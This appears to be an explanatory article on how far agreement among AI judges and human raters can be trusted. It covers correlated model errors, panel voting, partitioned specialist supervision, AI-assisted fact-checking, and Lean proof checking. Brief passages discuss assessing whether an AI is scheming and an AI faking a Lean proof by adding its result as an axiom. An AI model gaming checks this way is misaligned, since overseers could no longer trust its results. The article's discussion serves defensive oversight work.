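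Some pairs of models still chose the same letter far more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa already accounts for a model's general tendency to pick one letter, so something in the individual strings must have pushed both models toward the same answer. Perhaps a capital C early in the string makes the answer C more likely, but the researchers didn't identify the cause. Making the answers more random barely changed the pattern.

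A kappa of 0.35 is a lot of agreement. If two models each choose the four letters equally often, they agree on about 51% of the strings, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Two independent judges who were each right 69% of the time on real four-option questions would agree about as often. Anyone who inferred competence from agreement would therefore credit these models with 69% accuracy on questions that have no answer.

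An organiser can use the same idea to test how much evidence a panel's agreement provides. The control questions should resemble the real ones as closely as possible. For a panel that compares medical answers, they could be pairs of answers about an invented drug, with the usual differences in length, tone and citations. If the judges agree on 75% of real pairs and 52% of invented ones, something other than those features explains most of their agreement on the real pairs. If they agree on 73% of the invented pairs, their agreement on the real ones is hardly evidence of anything.

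Agreement on the controls doesn't prove that the judges are ignorant about the real questions, because a judge may rely on length only when it doesn't know the answer. Judges that don't agree on the controls may still share errors on the real questions. A control about an invented drug won't reveal a false belief that the models share about a real one, and random strings are even less like the real questions.

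### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other questions they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

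More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer, but in the larger collection a shared developer or underlying design mattered more. Kim and colleagues also point out a weakness in their measure, which treats all wrong options alike. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so two good models may choose the same one because it is the most reasonable mistake.

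Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every option. It compares how often two models would agree, *c*, with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate, *c₀*:

similarity = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀)

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so *c₀* is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

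Goel and colleagues divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so the trend doesn't seem to come from good models making mistakes only on hard questions.

Shared mistakes also affect the scores that judges give. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key, and they favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct, and Kim and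 colleagues found the same mechanism in their data.

The models in both studies are now old. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 much newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. It used 1,000 items from each of the three collections of human-labelled sentences that Kohli had used. The 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes on the three collections, fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth on each. All 32 disagreed with the human majority on 38, 8 and 4 items, respectively.

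By the formula, these figures imply mean correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's older models. Some companies have several models in the new panel, but only 42 of its 496 pairs are from the same company. Even if every such pair made identical mistakes, the remaining pairs would still average 0.44, 0.38 and 0.44, so the models' errors on these tasks seem to have become more alike.

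It is less clear whether they are all errors. On the main set of sentence pairs, the best of the new models agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, about the same as Qwen3-32B. Models have improved for years on other tasks but not on this one, which suggests that they are close to the limit of what the labels can measure. Part of the higher correlation may arise because good models agree with one another on sentences that the crowd misread.

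Li and colleagues measured how closely the panel's votes matched the whole spread of human opinion, so they didn't have to choose one right label. If 60% of people chose one label and 40% another, an ideal panel would split the same way. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

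A panel of better models will usually make fewer mistakes than a panel of weaker ones, even though its judges are more alike. But a second judge is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain, so an organiser can learn less from the judges' agreement as the models improve.

### When a panel beats its best member

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge on the panel, even if the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 87% of the time. Panels, like groups of doctors, work best when their members are about equally good and make different mistakes. Several studies from 2026 found panels that meet these conditions.

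*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports the largest gains. It used juries of models to assess other models' written reasoning and scored the juries on a 100-point accuracy measure called balanced F1. The best member of a jury of small and medium-sized open models scored 65.4, but the jury scored 80.8 after deliberating. A jury of large open models scored 10.8 points above its best member. A jury of leading models scored 84.4, barely more than the 83.9 of its strongest member, GPT-5.4. Without GPT-5.4, the jury of four scored 81.7, about 8 points above its best member.

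Other panels, including one with closely matched members, improved results only slightly or made them worse. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The most accurate panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because strong judges shared most of their errors. When the judges debated, they always did worse than the strongest participant, so deliberation can't be a general explanation for the gains in *Reasoning Jury*.

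*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models' majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, which beat 11 of the models but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Study | Panel | Best member | Panel's result |
|---|---|---|---|
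| Kohli, main set | Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Li and colleagues, sentence pairs, main set | 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Li and colleagues, sentence pairs, second set | The same 32 models | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| Li and colleagues, explanations | The same 32 models | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
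| *SLMJury* | Three small models | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| *Reasoning Jury*, small and medium open models | Open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| *Reasoning Jury*, leading models | Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

Mixing models usually beats asking one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of two to four different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than the same number of answers from one model. The test was a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to five problems. However, agreement within a mixed panel was a worse guide to whether its answer was right than agreement among one model's answers. On the web-page tests described earlier, Dooskin found no clear benefit from splitting 16 votes between two models, which is unsurprising if neither model could predict the winner.

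Choosing panel members from different companies is a crude way to get judges that make different mistakes, but it may help a little. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared panels of three on 243 records of AI agents' behaviour, and the two most accurate panels each had one model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. Adding two more judges to one of these panels raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.5% on the records where the panel reached a verdict. It also produced more ties, so the panel got about the same number of records right with five judges as with three.

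Li and colleagues chose panel members by the judges' actual errors. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong judges they removed had duplicated one another's votes. However, the researchers searched thousands of combinations and measured the gain on the same 1,000 items they used for the search, so a gain of 1 to 11 items could disappear on new ones.

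Panels also seem to do better when the judges have something to check against. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which three models, given the full grading context, together agreed with expert markers more closely than the best of them did alone, by up to 0.15 on a kappa scale. Such judges mainly have to compare an essay with the material in front of them, and their slips and differences in strictness can partly cancel out. Ignorance of the law would be harder to cancel out because the judges would tend to guess in the same way.

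On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested by Manrique and colleagues was right. Fifteen models guessing independently among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure alone can't support the paper's description of the group as collectively knowing the answers. The models' individual scores are better evidence that many of them know Colombian law.

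## What to do when no single rater can judge

When a check suggests that nobody in a pool knows enough to judge an item, another vote will not help, but the organiser can withhold the verdict, bring in a specialist, split the question into parts that someone can judge, show the raters more evidence, or use a check that needs no rater.

### Withholding the verdict or finding a specialist

Withholding a verdict keeps a guess from being recorded as a finding, though it adds no information about the right answer. If the verdicts are training data, it also keeps developers from rewarding a model based on that guess. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, giving no verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident would have raised its accuracy from 87.7% to about 92%. An organiser who does this should report how many items went unjudged, because the remaining items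 are easier and accuracy on them doesn't describe the whole set.

A specialist adds knowledge that the pool lacks, but a majority vote can make little use of it. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time on two-option questions joins ten people who are guessing, the majority of the eleven is right only about 60% of the time, because the specialist's vote decides the result only when the others split evenly. The organiser would do much better to confirm the specialist's accuracy with test questions and then let the specialist decide alone.

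### When each specialist knows only one field

Specialists who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out an option from their own field, as a cardiologist might rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from these judgments.

Each question has *K* options, one from each specialist's field. The organiser picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the option from that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" gives the right answer, and a "no" rules out one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, each equally likely because the choice was random.

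Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, and let *m* be the share of its answers that match the ruled-out option. If the rulings are correct, a right answer never matches. A wrong answer matches with probability 1/(*K* − 1), whichever wrong option the AI tends to choose. So

m = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1)m

With four options and a 10% match, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The paper uses *q*, the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, and gives the estimate as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). Substituting 1 − *m* for *q* produces the same formula.

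A ruling carries less information than a right answer. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the organiser needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many rulings as right answers. That is about 3.9 times as many for an AI that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time with 16 options. The "yes" replies make up some of the difference. If the organiser sends each of 400 four-option questions to one specialist, about 100 will come back with the right answer and 300 with a ruling. For an AI with 70% accuracy, the two together are worth about 178 right answers. They show how good the AI is across the whole set, but 300 of its answers still have no verdict except where they match a ruled-out option.

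The researchers tested the estimate on two small OpenAI models. The table gives averages over three runs, with the typical error of a single run after the ± sign. The runs with rulings alone used 300 questions, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimates also used the same number of right answers, plus *K* − 1 times as many rulings.

| Test | Accuracy on the full set | Estimated from rulings alone | Estimated from right answers and rulings |
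|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% ± 5.0 | 83.9% ± 1.6 |

Rulings alone gave roughly the right figure on average, but a single run could easily be off by eight points. They were nearly useless on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the AI had to choose among 16 industries. The estimate there was 11%, with a typical error of 16 points.

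The researchers also used the estimates to guide two programs that search automatically for better ways to prompt and combine models. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. The researchers tried both the corrected and the uncorrected score and reported whichever worked better, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the rulings from answer keys, so the experiments tested the arithmetic but not whether specialists can reliably rule out options.

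### When specialists rule out the right answer

Suppose a share *f* of the rulings eliminate the right answer, and the AI is as accurate on those questions as on the others. The formula then gives, on average,

A − f(KA − 1)

If specialists fail to recognise their own field in one case out of five, about 6% of their rulings on four-option questions are wrong. An AI that is right 70% of the time then appears to be right 59% of the time, and a perfect AI appears to be right 81% of the time. If the AI shares the specialists' misconception, it appears more accurate than it is. It avoids the right answer on the questions where they have wrongly ruled that answer out, so it never picks the ruled-out option on those questions, and an AI that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 76% of the time.

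If specialists know nothing and always say "no", the estimate is 1/*K*, or 25% with four options, however good the AI is. An organiser who gets 25% for several models that do well elsewhere should suspect the specialists. The organiser can also check the share of "yes" replies, which should be about 25% with four options. It falls to 20% if specialists miss their own field one time in five, unless they also say "yes" to some wrong options.

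The organiser must also keep specialists from choosing which wrong option to rule out. If they pick an obviously wrong one that accounts for only a tenth of the AI's mistakes, the match rate falls to 3% and an accuracy of 70% is estimated as 91%. If they pick the most tempting wrong option, and the AI chooses it whenever it makes a mistake, the estimate drops to 10%.

### Splitting a question into parts

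Partitioned supervision needs a list of possible answers, each corresponding to a field. Some open-ended problems can take that form. When an online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. For other problems, the organiser can try to divide the reasoning into smaller questions and use the answers to reach a verdict on the whole. This gives raters something they can judge, which another vote on the original question would not.

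However, small mistakes add up. If a conclusion depends on twenty steps, and raters have an independent 98% chance of judging each step correctly, they have only a 67% chance of judging all twenty correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a question in AI safety research is split into parts, some parts will remain hard to judge. Their example is assessing whether a new AI system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. One part might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that cites the experiment. Most existing methods for splitting questions assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

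They also expect the errors in different parts to be linked. Suppose ten papers each test for scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, the risk is about 5%. Checking each pair of papers for links may not be enough, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are.

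Linked errors do less harm to a chain of twenty steps, because if mistakes cluster in some chains, more of the other chains are free of them. They are most dangerous when several pieces of evidence are supposed to back one another up, as in a safety assessment. Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer links to work out, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI selects those papers, the assessment depends on the AI's judgment of which ones matter.

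They still consider splitting useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true of AI safety research. One test they propose is to have non-experts use such methods on problems experts can already judge, so the experts' answers can serve as ground truth.

### Giving raters evidence with an AI assistant

Reliable evidence can help raters a great deal. In *JuryProbe*, trusted references let the judges reject every corrupted claim. Jain and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which an AI assistant searched the web for evidence and could misread what it found.

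The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable checks that gave its most common verdict. When that share was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. The other 280 sentences went to human raters, who decided by majority vote. This arrangement was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

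The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than the people were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of help clearly raised it.

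Raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Because these raters all see the same verdict, a majority vote can't remove the mistakes it causes. Another group saw the AI argue for both possible verdicts. This neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because they ignored the long text.

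A larger group of 264 raters then judged the sentences with the evidence in front of them. Their majority vote raised the arrangement's overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers compared this with 89.3% in the first round, but many of the raters had practised since then. In a third round, experienced raters without assistance brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, with fewer ratings per sentence. Practice may therefore explain much of the improvement.

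By the third round, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the 280 sentences. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided. An organiser who provides an assistant therefore needs to keep testing raters with and without it, because an assistant that helps beginners can make the same people less accurate a few rounds later.

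### Replacing judgment with proof checking

A computer can check the answers to some questions. A circuit simulator would settle the counter question on which eleven people voted 7 to 4, if someone entered the right circuit. In mathematics, people and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for research at this level.

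Xena, a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. All three were withdrawn because of the same error, so they count as a single case and are weak evidence about the rest. But Lean is good at catching a sign error that breaks a proof, and it would reject the proof even if a hundred readers overlooked the error.

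Lean checks a proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

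A statement that is too weak is a more serious problem, because its proof can pass. If the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by four, a case that Fermat himself could prove, the check would succeed without establishing the full theorem. In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented the code as formal versions of "many of the proofs", and OpenAI promised to add more.

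Comparing a statement with its formal version is usually much easier than checking the proof. Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake in the Fermat example. Bowkis and colleagues hope for this kind of split, where the computer checks the long proof and people answer a shorter question. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

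For some theorems, even the shorter question takes a lot of checking. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition could easily have made the statement false.

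The organiser also has to make sure that the check took place. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to confirm that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last check, an AI could add the desired result as an axiom. Even compiling the code can be difficult. Xena's author couldn't compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

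The official Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The organiser writes the intended statement in a separate trusted file. The tool builds the proof in isolation, in case the code is malicious, then rechecks it and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. It can also run a second checker, which helps because Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Someone who understands the problem must still write the trusted statement correctly.
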